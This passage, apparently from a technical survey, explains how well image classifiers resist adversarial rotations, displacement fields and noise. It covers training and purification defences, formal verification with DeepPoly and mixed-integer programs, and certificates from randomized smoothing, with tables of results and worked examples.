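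Engstrom and colleagues also tested defences against movement. Worst-of-ten training applies ten random movements to each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the grid attack from 31 to 53 per cent, while training on random movements reached 33 per cent. Classifying several randomly moved copies of the image and taking the most common label raised it further, to 56 per cent.

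### Resisting several kinds of change

A useful classifier would have to resist noise and deformation together. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this is nearly impossible in one simple setting. Their artificial images have one informative pixel, whose value is close to the label y (either +1 or −1), and d weak pixels, whose values vary widely around an average of yη. Here η is a small number that shrinks as d grows.

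Noise of size 2η can reverse the average of every weak pixel, from yη to −yη. To resist noise, a classifier must therefore rely on the informative pixel. A rotation or translation can move this pixel to any of N positions and hide it among the weak ones, so a classifier that resists movement must rely on the weak pixels. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the average of the two error rates is at least

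1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the second term is at most a constant divided by √N. With many possible positions, no classifier can do much better than guessing. Real images contain many more clues, so the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that resists both.

In their experiments, the conflict was milder. They attacked each training image with noise and with movement, and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. On MNIST, the resulting network stayed correct under both attacks for 83.8 per cent of images. A network trained only on noise reached 91.4 per cent against noise, and one trained only on movement reached 94.6 per cent against movement. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on both attacks stayed correct under both for 65.7 per cent of images, while one trained only on noise reached 71.0 per cent against noise.

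An attacker can also combine the two, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. Combined attacks reduced the accuracy of the jointly trained networks to 62.6 per cent on MNIST and 56.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore resist each attack at full strength and still fail when weaker versions of both are combined.

Kang and colleagues found a similar drawback for elastic deformations. None of their networks trained on both ℓ∞ noise and Elastic matched the best networks trained on Elastic alone. With an Elastic limit of 8 pixels, joint training scored 43 against Elastic, compared with 91 for Elastic training alone. Resistance to ℓ2 noise also appeared to carry over to Elastic at small strengths but not at large ones, so testing at a single strength can be misleading.

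Dai and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by adding a penalty during training:

λ × average over images of max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂.

Here h(x) is the list of the network's scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages the network from changing its scores much under attack, even when the label stays the same. The table follows a CIFAR-10 network trained first on ℓ2 noise, then briefly on stAdv alone, and finally briefly on ℓ∞ noise alone.

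| Stage | Penalty | Unattacked accuracy | Under ℓ2 noise | Under stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | no | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% |
| ℓ2 noise | yes | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% |
| then stAdv | no | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% |
| then stAdv | yes | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% |
| then ℓ∞ noise | no | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% |
| then ℓ∞ noise | yes | 88.74% | 69.15% | 47.33% |

Without the penalty, the network loses most of its resistance to deformation as soon as it trains on noise again. The penalty also makes the network fairly resistant to stAdv even before it trains on deformed images. The size of this benefit varies, and in a separate comparison with half the penalty weight, accuracy under stAdv was only 17 per cent.

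Dai and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that bounds the difference between a network's losses under two attacks by how far each attack can move the network's scores. Training on noise limits only one of these distances, so the theorem does not guarantee any resistance to deformation. For the main noise results, they used AutoAttack, a demanding collection of attacks, but they tested deformations with only a 20-step search, so a stronger search might lower the figures for stAdv.

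Another approach trains networks against any change that a perceptual distance rates as small. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with the distance LPIPS. Their network was 32.5 per cent accurate on 100 ImageNet categories when an attacker could use whichever of five attacks, including stAdv, worked best on each image. That was more than twice the accuracy of networks trained on individual attacks. But *R-LPIPS* (2023) found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way was highly vulnerable to attacks that used a more robust version of the distance.

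### Cleaning the image first

Some defences process the image to remove the attack and leave the classifier unchanged. The simplest replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. Xiao and colleagues applied this blur to images deformed by stAdv. It restored accuracy to between 59 and 80 per cent on the MNIST networks, and to 45 and 50 per cent on the two CIFAR-10 networks.

They then treated the averaging as an extra first layer of the network and ran stAdv on the whole system. This adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, brought the success rate back to nearly 100 per cent. It works because blurring spreads the effect of a shift without removing it. If shifting a vertical edge changes one column of pixels by 0.3, the blur changes three columns by 0.1 each, and a classifier can still respond to the total.

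Newer methods clean images with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. They add some random noise to the attacked image and then use the model to remove it, which may also remove the attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) included stAdv in its tests and reported large improvements over earlier defences. The method is too slow for real-time use and does not protect against changes in colour.

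Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because their random noise and many processing steps interfere with gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the concern that this randomness gives a false sense of robustness. *DiffAttack* (2023) had already used an attack designed for these purifiers to break defences that had resisted earlier attacks.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why one standard test fails on diffusion purifiers. The test computes gradients as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. This assumption is nearly true for blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion models noticeably alter even clean images. The same paper finds that purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response. More often they weaken the attack or redirect its effect, which an attacker who can predict the result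 could exploit. The good results against stAdv in 2022 are therefore weak evidence that purifiers would withstand a displacement field designed specifically against them.

### Upper and lower bounds

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are the lower and upper bounds on r, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted deformation:

certified accuracy ≤ r ≤ accuracy under attack.

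The noise-trained MNIST network shows how loose the upper bound can be. The gradient search alone would have suggested 81 per cent robustness to rotations and translations, but the grid search proved that the true share was at most 1.2 per cent. Even the grid gives only an upper bound, because it moves digits in steps of 1.5 pixels, rotates them in steps of 2 degrees, and doesn't test anything in between.

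No such check is possible for free displacement fields. A field for an MNIST digit has 1,568 numbers, and trying just two values for each would take 2^1568 runs. Random sampling does not help much either, because an attacker needs only one field that changes the label. If 10,000 random fields all fail to change it, we can infer only that probably fewer than about 0.03 per cent of such fields would.

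The uncertainty is greatest for defended networks. When an attack leaves an ordinary network with less than 1 per cent accuracy, r must lie between 0 and 1 per cent, and a proof could barely narrow that range. But when an attack leaves a defended network with 60 per cent accuracy, r could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. Running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail lowers the upper bound, but raising the lower bound requires a certificate.

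### The case for testing

The main argument for testing is that it works on networks of any size, because an attacker only needs to run the network and, for gradient methods, compute its gradients. Kang and colleagues applied the same tests to small networks and to one trained on about a billion images. Exact verification, by contrast, is feasible mainly for small networks, such as the MNIST network in the experiments by Ruoss and colleagues.

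Certified accuracy can also be too low to be useful. Tramèr and Boneh note that provable bounds are much weaker than the robustness measured after adversarial training, and they expect the gap to widen when a proof has to cover several kinds of change. A certified accuracy of 10 per cent may mean that the classifier is fragile or that the proof method is too crude. A successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled, and it produces an image that engineers can examine and use for training.

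Certificates cover only the changes named in advance. A proof for displacement fields does not apply if an attacker also adds a little noise, but a tester can try the combination straight away. This flexibility matters because, as *Position* (2024) notes, there is little theory to predict which untested attacks a defence will resist. Broad testing takes more computing time, though, and the same paper points out that a later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark defines 18 attacks but, for this reason, uses only eight for evaluation.

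Testing may be the only practical way to compare two large classifiers, but each attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and an unsuitable attack can rank the classifiers wrongly. Under the gradient search, the noise-trained MNIST network scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, at 81 per cent against 80. Under the grid search, the noise-trained network scored 1 per cent and the ordinary one 26. A fair comparison therefore needs attacks adapted to each defence, including some that do not use gradients.

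## Formal verification of all small displacement fields

A failed search for an adversarial field does not prove that none exists. The method that Ruoss and colleagues published in 2020 can often determine whether one exists for small networks and shifts of up to about half a pixel, and it was the first to do so for free displacement fields. Given an image, a maximum displacement δ and, optionally, a smoothness bound γ, the method tries to prove that no permitted field changes the network's label.

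The program encloses all the permitted deformed images in a convex relaxation, a set described by linear inequalities. It then works out what scores the network can produce on that set. If the correct label always has the highest score, the network is certified against every permitted field, including those no attack has tried. If the proof fails, the network may still be stable.

### The exact range of each pixel

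The program begins with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. A reading point can move to infinitely many positions, but bilinear interpolation makes it enough to check a few. Inside a square formed by four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated value has the form

A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,

where v and w are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the reading point, and the constants depend on the four pixel values. With v fixed, this is a straight-line function of w, so it has its lowest and highest values at the ends of the line. The extremes over any region inside the square therefore lie on the region's boundary.

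If δ limits the horizontal and vertical shifts separately, the reading point can move anywhere in a small square around its starting position. For δ below one pixel, the pixel grid cuts this square into four rectangles. One coordinate is fixed along each side of a rectangle, so the extremes must lie at the corners. The four rectangles have nine distinct corners, at horizontal and vertical shifts of −δ, 0 or δ. The program reads the image at these nine points and keeps the smallest and largest values.

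The pixel from the first section has the value 0.2, with 0.6 to its right, 0.4 below it and 1.0 diagonally below to the right. With δ = 0.5, the corners of the lower right rectangle have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.55. The pixel's value therefore stays between 0.2 and 0.55 while its reading point is in that rectangle. The values at the other five corners depend on the neighbours above and to the left, and may widen the range.

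Other ways of measuring a shift take more computation. If δ limits the sum of the horizontal and vertical parts, the reachable region is a diamond. The value along its slanted sides is quadratic, so the program also checks the turning point. If δ limits the ordinary length of the shift, the region is a disc, and finding the extremes on its rim means solving a fourth-degree equation. Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximate solutions from gradient descent or Newton's method would not guarantee valid bounds. They use the Durand–Kerner method and describe this as an analytical calculation, but that method is also iterative, so the ranges for discs are exact only up to its numerical error.

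### Linking pixel values to shifts

A smoothness bound limits the shifts, but the network receives only pixel values. To use the bound, the program needs to know how each pixel's value depends on its shift. It encloses this relation between two planes:

λ₀ + λ₁v + λ₂w ≤ pixel value ≤ υ₀ + υ₁v + υ₂w,

where v and w are now the horizontal and vertical parts of the shift. For the lower plane, the program considers all planes that lie on or below the pixel's value at the nine corner points and picks the one with the smallest total gap. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Checking nine points is enough because the pixel's value minus a plane still has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw on each rectangle, so its minimum again lies at a corner. The upper plane works the same way in reverse.

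Verifiers for rotation already used linear bounds of this kind. In a rotation, one angle determines the shift of every pixel, which links the pixels automatically. In a free field, each pixel has its own v and w, so the planes alone do not connect one pixel to the next. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add the smoothness bound directly. For every pair of neighbouring pixels i and j, they require

−γ ≤ vᵢ − vⱼ ≤ γ and −γ ≤ wᵢ − wⱼ ≤ γ.

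An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, 1,568 shift components and 1,512 pairs of neighbours. All the constraints are linear, so another linear program can minimise any weighted sum of pixel values subject to these constraints.

### Passing the set through the network

Ruoss and colleagues use two main verifiers for the network itself. The faster one is DeepPoly, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes as one of the most widely used tools of its type. For each unit, DeepPoly stores a lowest and a highest value, plus a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in the previous layer's units.

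Weighted sums cause no loss of precision at this step. As *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) explains, the approximation comes from ReLU units whose input may be either positive or negative. Suppose such a unit computes y = max(0, x), and x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. DeepPoly replaces the bent curve with the bounds

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) and either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x.

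It keeps only one of the two lower bounds. If the sign of x is certain, no approximation is necessary.

To bound the margin between two labels, DeepPoly works backwards from the scores, a process called backsubstitution. Layer by layer, it replaces each unit with its lower bound if the unit's weight is positive and with its upper bound if the weight is negative, until only pixels remain. The verifier then inserts the lowest or highest value of each pixel, unless there is a smoothness bound, in which case it solves the linear program with the planes and the smoothness constraints.

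The slower verifier uses a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be integers. It gives each undecided ReLU unit a switch z that is 0 or 1. If z = 0, the input is at most zero and the output is zero. If z = 1, the input is at least zero and the output equals it. This encoding describes the network exactly, but the number of possible switch settings doubles with every undecided unit. A solver can rule out many settings at once, but large networks may still take too long.

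### A network with two pixels

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two input pixels, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. A row with the brightness values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, in which the inputs are the two middle pixels, reproduces their numbers. With δ = 0.5, x₀ can range from 0 to 0.25 and x₁ from 0.25 to 0.75. The network has two hidden ReLU units:

a = max(0, 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₀ + 0.125).

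The correct label's score is b − a and the rival's is −2a, so the margin is a + b, which is 0.625 for the undeformed image.

Simple interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each quantity. Here it gives a range of 0 to 0.5 for a and 0.125 to 0.875 for b. The correct class's score then lies between −0.375 and 0.875, and the rival's between −1 and 0. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. This happens because both scores contain a, but interval arithmetic lets a have a different value in each.

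Backsubstitution avoids this by bounding the margin directly. DeepPoly uses a ≥ 0 and b ≥ x₁ − x₀ + 0.125, so

margin ≥ x₁ − x₀ + 0.125 ≥ 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125.

The margin is positive for every permitted field, which proves the label.

In a harder version of the network, the constant in b is −0.125 instead of 0.125. The same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.125, which proves nothing. In this worst case, x₁ is at its lowest and x₀ at its highest, so the reading point of x₁ moves half a pixel left and that of x₀ half a pixel right.

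The planes do not help on their own. Let v₀ and v₁ be the horizontal shifts of the two pixels. The planes give x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v₀ and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5v₁, so

margin ≥ 0.25 + 0.5v₁ − 0.25v₀.

With v₁ = −0.5 and v₀ = 0.5, the right-hand side is again −0.125. But a smoothness bound of γ = 0.25 forbids this combination, because the two shifts differ by a whole pixel. Rewriting the expression so that the difference appears gives

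margin ≥ 0.25 + 0.25v₁ + 0.25(v₁ − v₀) ≥ 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625.

The label is proved. For any γ up to 1, the same steps give a bound of 0.125 − 0.25γ, so the proof works whenever γ is below 0.5.

The harder network is safe even without a smoothness bound. A ReLU output is never less than its input, so a + b is at least (2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25) + (x₁ − x₀ − 0.125), which equals x₀ + 0.125. Since x₀ cannot be negative, the margin is at least 0.125. DeepPoly could not prove this because it kept the bound a ≥ 0 and discarded the bound a ≥ 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25. A mixed-integer program would have proved it from the pixel ranges alone. In this example, the smoothness bound makes up for DeepPoly's approximation of the ReLU.

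### Certification rates

The main experiments used 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all the networks were trained to be robust. One small MNIST network was trained with PGD on displacement fields of up to half a pixel. The others in the table below were trained with DiffAI, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs during training and rewards bounds that prove that the network predicts the right label. This training was against pixel noise, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

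The table gives the percentage of images certified at δ = 0.4, where δ limits each coordinate of the shift. The number before the slash is for DeepPoly, and the number after it is for the mixed-integer program, which had a five-minute limit.

| Network | No limit on γ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, PGD | 6 / 89 | 40 / 91 | 75 / 98 | 77 / 99 |
| MNIST small, DiffAI | 74 / 76 | 75 / 84 | 77 / 92 | 77 / 92 |
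| MNIST large, DiffAI | 78 / 84 | 78 / 90 | 78 / 90 | 78 / 92 |
| CIFAR-10 small, DiffAI | 31 / 38 | 32 / 46 | 35 / 67 | 37 / 69 |
| CIFAR-10 medium, DiffAI | 36 / 42 | 37 / 51 | 43 / 57 | 43 / 58 |

DeepPoly's rate for the PGD network rises from 6 to 77 per cent as γ shrinks. On the DiffAI networks it rises by at most seven points, even though the mixed-integer rates rise by up to 31 points. The benefit of smoothness therefore depends heavily on the verifier and on how the network was trained.

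DeepPoly can also rank networks wrongly by robustness. With no limit on γ, it certifies 74 per cent of images for the small DiffAI network and 6 per cent for the PGD network. The mixed-integer program certifies 76 and 89 per cent respectively, so the PGD network is more robust. DiffAI training mainly made its network easier to verify with simple bounds.

For the small DiffAI network on MNIST, the mixed-integer rate of 76 per cent appears to be exact. The pixel ranges are exact for greyscale images without a smoothness bound, and the program represents the network exactly. Verification took 1.7 seconds per image on average, or 170 seconds for all 100 images, so no run can have reached the five-minute limit. The remaining images must therefore have an adversarial field within 0.4 pixels. Ruoss and colleagues show one digit for which their attack found no adversarial field with δ = 0.3, although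 the failed proof implies that one exists.

Most other mixed-integer rates are lower bounds, because the solver may have run out of time. For example, the PGD network's rate at γ = 0.001 is 98 per cent for δ = 0.3 and 99 per cent for δ = 0.4, but true robustness can't increase with δ, since every field permitted at 0.3 is also permitted at 0.4. When the smoothness bound applies, the planes add a further approximation, so an adversarial field may not exist even if the solver finishes without finding a proof.

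Certification quickly becomes harder as δ grows. For the PGD network with no limit on γ, DeepPoly's rate falls from 51 per cent at δ = 0.3 to zero at δ = 0.5, and the mixed-integer rate falls from 97 to 76 per cent. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the mixed-integer rate falls from 47 to 32 per cent.

The shape of the permitted region matters too. These are the mixed-integer rates for the small DiffAI network on MNIST, again with no limit on γ:

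| δ (pixels) | Sum of both coordinates (diamond) | Ordinary length (disc) | Larger coordinate (square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 74% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 33% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 13% | 5% |

At δ = 0.5, changing from a disc to a square lowers the rate by 24 points, because the square permits longer diagonal shifts.

### Network size and running time

The method is included in ERAN, an open-source verifier from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab. ERAN's documentation lists the sizes of most of the networks. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 residual network with about 108,000 units, which they trained with another method designed to produce provable robustness. The table gives the average time per image at δ = 0.4 on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

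| Network | Units | DeepPoly, no limit on γ | DeepPoly, γ = 0.1 | Mixed-integer, no limit on γ | Mixed-integer, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, PGD | 3,604 | 0.8 s | 9.4 s | 48.6 s | 71.3 s |
| MNIST small, DiffAI | 3,604 | 0.1 s | 3.1 s | 1.7 s | 15.9 s |
| MNIST large, DiffAI | 48,064 | 19.8 s | 65.1 s | 275.5 s | 261.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 small, DiffAI | 4,852 | 0.2 s | 94.7 s | 59.1 s | 363.3 s |
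| CIFAR-10 medium, DiffAI | 7,144 | 0.6 s | 86.2 s | 153.4 s | 333.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 residual | 108,000 | 77 s | 394 s | 446 s | 1,168 s |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, adding smoothness made DeepPoly more than 400 times slower and raised its rate by one percentage point. The slowdown comes from solving linear programs instead of simply inserting pixel ranges. On the residual network, smoothness raised DeepPoly's rate from 72 to 76 per cent and the mixed-integer rate from 87 to 89 per cent. The solver had ten minutes instead of five for this network.

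A third verifier, k-ReLU, analyses small groups of ReLU units together. On the PGD network at δ = 0.4, it certified 24 per cent of images with no limit on γ and 51 per cent with γ = 0.1. These rates are well above DeepPoly's but far below the mixed-integer rates. k-ReLU was also slower than the mixed-integer program on this network, at 176 and 285 seconds per image.

### Which deformations the highest rates cover

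The highest rates occur at γ = 0.001, which permits almost nothing but uniform shifts of the image. The 99 per cent rate for the PGD network therefore covers little more than shifts of a digit by up to 0.4 pixels. Such a proof is useful, but it excludes nearly all the bending that attacks such as ADef and stAdv rely on.

With γ = 0.01, the shifts at opposite corners can differ by 0.54 pixels, which allows a slight stretch or twist of the whole digit but little local bending. With γ = 0.1, a field can change from 0.4 pixels left to 0.4 pixels right over a distance of eight pixels, so one stroke of a digit can move relative to another. The mixed-integer rates at this setting, between 84 and 91 per cent on MNIST, are therefore better evidence of resistance to smooth adversarial deformations than the higher rates at smaller γ.

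The rates without a smoothness bound reflect the strongest guarantee, because they also cover ragged fields such as the chessboard. Many of those fields would visibly damage the image if the shifts were larger. This set is wider than necessary for modeling an attacker who needs a natural-looking picture, and certification may fail because of a field that the attacker would not use.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

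The CIFAR-10 percentages need converting to certified accuracy. The residual network classified only 27.7 per cent of test images correctly, yet its certification rate reached 89 per cent, so the rate must be a share of the correctly classified images. ERAN prints the same ratio.

Multiplying the accuracy by the certification rate gives an estimated certified accuracy of about 25 per cent for the residual network with γ = 0.1. For the small CIFAR-10 network, which had an accuracy of 42.6 per cent, the mixed-integer certification rates at δ = 0.4 give certified accuracies of about 16 per cent with no limit on γ, 20 per cent with γ = 0.1 and 29 per cent with γ = 0.001. Random guessing among ten categories would be 10 per cent accurate. These estimates are rough because the accuracy comes from the full test set and the certification rate from 100 images.

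The conversion changes little on MNIST because the three networks had accuracies between 94.5 and 97.5 per cent. The low accuracy on CIFAR-10 results from the training rather than the proof method, but anyone who wants the certificates has to accept it. An ordinary classifier with much higher accuracy might have no certificates.

### Half a pixel against the size of real attacks

The smooth fields in these tests move no coordinate by more than half a pixel. The successful ADef attacks of Alaifari and colleagues on ordinary MNIST networks had an average displacement size of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels in Euclidean length. A certificate for half a pixel would not cover most fields of that size.

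The comparison is rough. ADef attacked networks that had no robust training, while every certified network had some. The main certification tests limit each coordinate of a displacement separately, so they permit diagonal shifts of up to 0.71 pixels. ADef also may not find the smallest adversarial field for an image. Its average includes images that needed much less than a pixel, so it does not show that ordinary networks are safe below one pixel.

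The nearest match in size is the small DiffAI network with δ = 0.9, measured as ordinary length and with no limit on γ. The mixed-integer program certified 13 per cent of images. It took 11.5 seconds on average, so at most three of the 100 runs can have reached the time limit. For at least 84 per cent of the images, the proof therefore failed because an adversarial field exists. A better verifier could certify at most another 3 per cent, and any further gain would require a more robust network.

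Some of those fields may be too irregular to go unnoticed. Ruoss and colleagues report no certification rates for smooth fields beyond half a pixel, so it is unclear how many of the images would be safe if γ were 0.1. This matters because attacks on MNIST typically use smooth fields of about a pixel.

### Colour, rounding and larger images

The box of pixel ranges is exact only for images with one colour channel, because it lets the three channels of a colour image vary separately. Ruoss and colleagues tried to measure the resulting error by sampling 10,000 displacement fields with δ = 1. The ranges of values in the sampled images covered 98.84 per cent of the calculated box for CIFAR-10 and 98.76 per cent for ImageNet, so they concluded that the bounds are reasonably tight.

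This test can't detect the main problem with colour images, which is that the box allows combinations of channel values that no deformation can produce. The test compares the calculated and sampled ranges of each channel separately, and those ranges are exact. Greyscale MNIST images, for which the box has no such error, gave almost the same figure of 99.10 per cent. The size of the error is unknown because the true volume of the reachable set is too hard to compute. The error can make the program miss certificates but can't make it issue false ones.

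Floating-point rounding could in principle make a certificate false. According to the SRI Lab's documentation, ERAN accounts for this rounding except in the linear and mixed-integer solver that it uses to refine results. The mixed-integer certificates and any proof that uses the smoothness constraints depend on such a solver. The method behind them is mathematically sound, but they also rely on the solver's arithmetic being accurate enough. The risk is greatest when the proved margin is very close to zero.

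Ruoss and colleagues did not certify any ImageNet network. They explain that ordinary ImageNet networks are not provably robust and that adversarially trained ones have very low accuracy, whether or not certification is required. The obstacle is the networks rather than preparing the images. Computing the pixel ranges takes at most 0.02 seconds per image, even for ImageNet. Computing the planes takes 236 seconds on average for ImageNet, compared with 1.63 for MNIST and 5.03 for CIFAR-10, but this work could be split across many processors.

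They expect that better robust training would immediately make ImageNet certificates possible. This is plausible for the pixel ranges, which any verifier can accept, but less certain for smooth fields. A 224×224 photograph has 100,352 shift components, and the linear programs inside the network would have to handle many of them. The reported ImageNet times do not include that step.

The certificates also do not cover large rotations. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the long shifts far from the centre and to large differences between neighbouring shifts, and recommend specialised verifiers for this case. On an MNIST digit, the limit on shift length is the tighter restriction. A certificate with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 covers a rotation of only about two degrees. At that angle, the corners already move by half a pixel in one coordinate, while neighbouring shifts differ by less than 0.04.

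### Later verifiers

As of late 2026, no deterministic verifier for free displacement fields appears to have replaced this one. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) objects that methods based on linear or mixed-integer programs work only for small networks and datasets. Its own method handles larger networks by giving a statistical guarantee instead of a deterministic one.

Later deterministic work has mostly covered transformations that a few parameters can describe. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) deals with rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, as does the 2026 verifier of Cohen and colleagues. Durand and colleagues extend the approach to changes of camera position. In their survey of related work, they list pixel flow among the changes that noise bounds fail to capture, but name no newer verifier for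 it. These verifiers suit applications such as aircraft landing, where engineers know which transformations to expect, but do not cover an attacker who can bend the image freely.

The tools for analysing the network have since improved. Durand and colleagues describe branch and bound as the current state of the art. It splits a difficult proof into smaller cases and uses fast approximations on each. α-β-CROWN, a verifier that uses this technique, has dominated recent verification competitions. Such a verifier could take the pixel ranges of Ruoss and colleagues directly as input, but smooth fields would need one that also accepts linear constraints between inputs. Newer tools might therefore certify more of the images for which DeepPoly was too loose or the solver ran out of time, but they could not certify images for which an adversarial field exists.

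## Statistical certificates from randomly displaced copies of an image

The statistical guarantees of *DeformRS* come from randomized smoothing, which has the network classify many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. Alfarra and colleagues make the copies by moving pixels at random, which gives certificates against free displacement fields. These certificates cover very little overall movement and assume that the random shifts act on the undeformed image, which a deployed system does not have.

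### Voting over noisy copies

Smoothing began with pixel noise. In the standard version, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P[f(x + noise) = c].

Suppose an attacker changes the image by an amount with ℓ2 norm r. The noisy copies of the changed image then form the same cloud as before, moved by a distance r. If r is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so a label that is common in one must be fairly common in the other. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the limits. If a label has probability p on the original image, its probability on the changed image lies between

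Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. In the worst case, the first drops to its lower limit while the second rises to its upper limit. The winner still stays ahead if

r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This bound holds for a network of any size and design, but the network has to recognise noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothing tends to work poorly unless the network trains on noisy copies. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to recognise.

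### From brightness to position

Alfarra and colleagues apply the same argument to coordinates. For a fixed image x, the network's output on the deformed image x^τ depends only on the shifts, which are two numbers per pixel. The smoothing theorem holds for any function of those numbers, including this one, which samples the image at the shifted positions, interpolates and then runs a network.

The program draws a random field η whose horizontal and vertical shifts are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. It classifies x^η, repeats this many times and counts the labels. The theorem states that the vote stays the same for every attacker's field τ with

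‖τ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where ‖τ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts in the image. If the random shifts are instead uniform between −λ and λ, the guarantee covers fields whose absolute shifts add up to at most λ(pA − pB).

Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the program estimates it. Alfarra and colleagues use 100 displaced copies to choose the candidate label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They measure positions on a scale from −1 to 1 across the image, so a σ of 0.1 is 1.6 pixels in a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 photograph.

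Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate label. The true probability could be slightly below 0.9, so the program uses a cautious lower bound, here 0.897. It computes this bound by a method that overestimates the true probability at most once in a thousand runs. The remaining probability might all belong to one rival, so pB could be as high as 0.103. The values of Φ⁻¹ are then 1.265 and −1.265, and the certified radius is

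(1.6/2) × (1.265 + 1.265) = 2.02 pixels.

The failure probability of 0.001 is the chance that an unlucky sample produces too large a radius, not the attacker's chance of success. If the estimate is sound, no field within the radius changes the vote.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, or 6.1 pixels in this example. With 1,000 copies, the largest certified radius would be about 2.5σ.

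### What a radius of two pixels allows

The certified networks are ResNet-18s, a common design much larger than the networks formal verifiers can handle. The table gives their certified accuracy against free displacement fields with σ = 0.1.

| Radius (pixels) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 46.9% |
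| 6 | 0% | 32.1% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

For a radius of 2 pixels, the main text gives 90 per cent on MNIST and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the 69.5 per cent in the detailed results, and Alfarra and colleagues do not explain the difference. Each column drops to zero at the bottom because the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 5.3 pixels on MNIST and 6.1 on CIFAR-10.

A radius of 2 pixels does not mean that every pixel may move by 2 pixels, because all the positions in the image share it. If every pixel of a 32 by 32 image moves by the same distance s, the norm of the field is

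√(32 × 32 × s²) = 32s.

A radius of 2 therefore allows an even shift of the whole image by only 2/32, or about 0.06 pixels. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, it would allow 0.009 pixels. The same radius allows much larger displacements when only a few pixels move. A single pixel can move by 2 pixels, or a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by half a pixel.

A translation of 2 pixels has a norm of 64 on a CIFAR-10 image. Alfarra and colleagues give the formula as √(2MN) for an image of M by N pixels, which would yield 45, but the correct formula is 2√(MN). The correction strengthens their conclusion that free-field certificates cover only imperceptible deformations.

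Smoothing certificates and deterministic certificates for free displacement fields cover different sets of deformations. A formal verifier that allows each coordinate to shift by up to 0.4 pixels on an MNIST digit covers some fields with a norm of 15.8. Smoothing certified at most about 5 per cent of digits even at the smaller radius of 10. But it also covers a single pixel moving by 2 pixels, which this verifier's certificates exclude.

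The radius looks more useful when compared with the attacks of Xiao and colleagues. If their unit is the width of the image, their fields for CIFAR-10 had a root mean square shift of about 0.09 pixels. Multiplying by 32 gives a norm of 2.9, and smoothing certified 63 per cent of images at a radius of 3. The typical field for a digit would have a norm of about 41, far larger than any radius certified in these experiments. This compares only the sizes of the deformations, since Xiao and colleagues attacked unsmoothed networks.

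### Why the radius stays small

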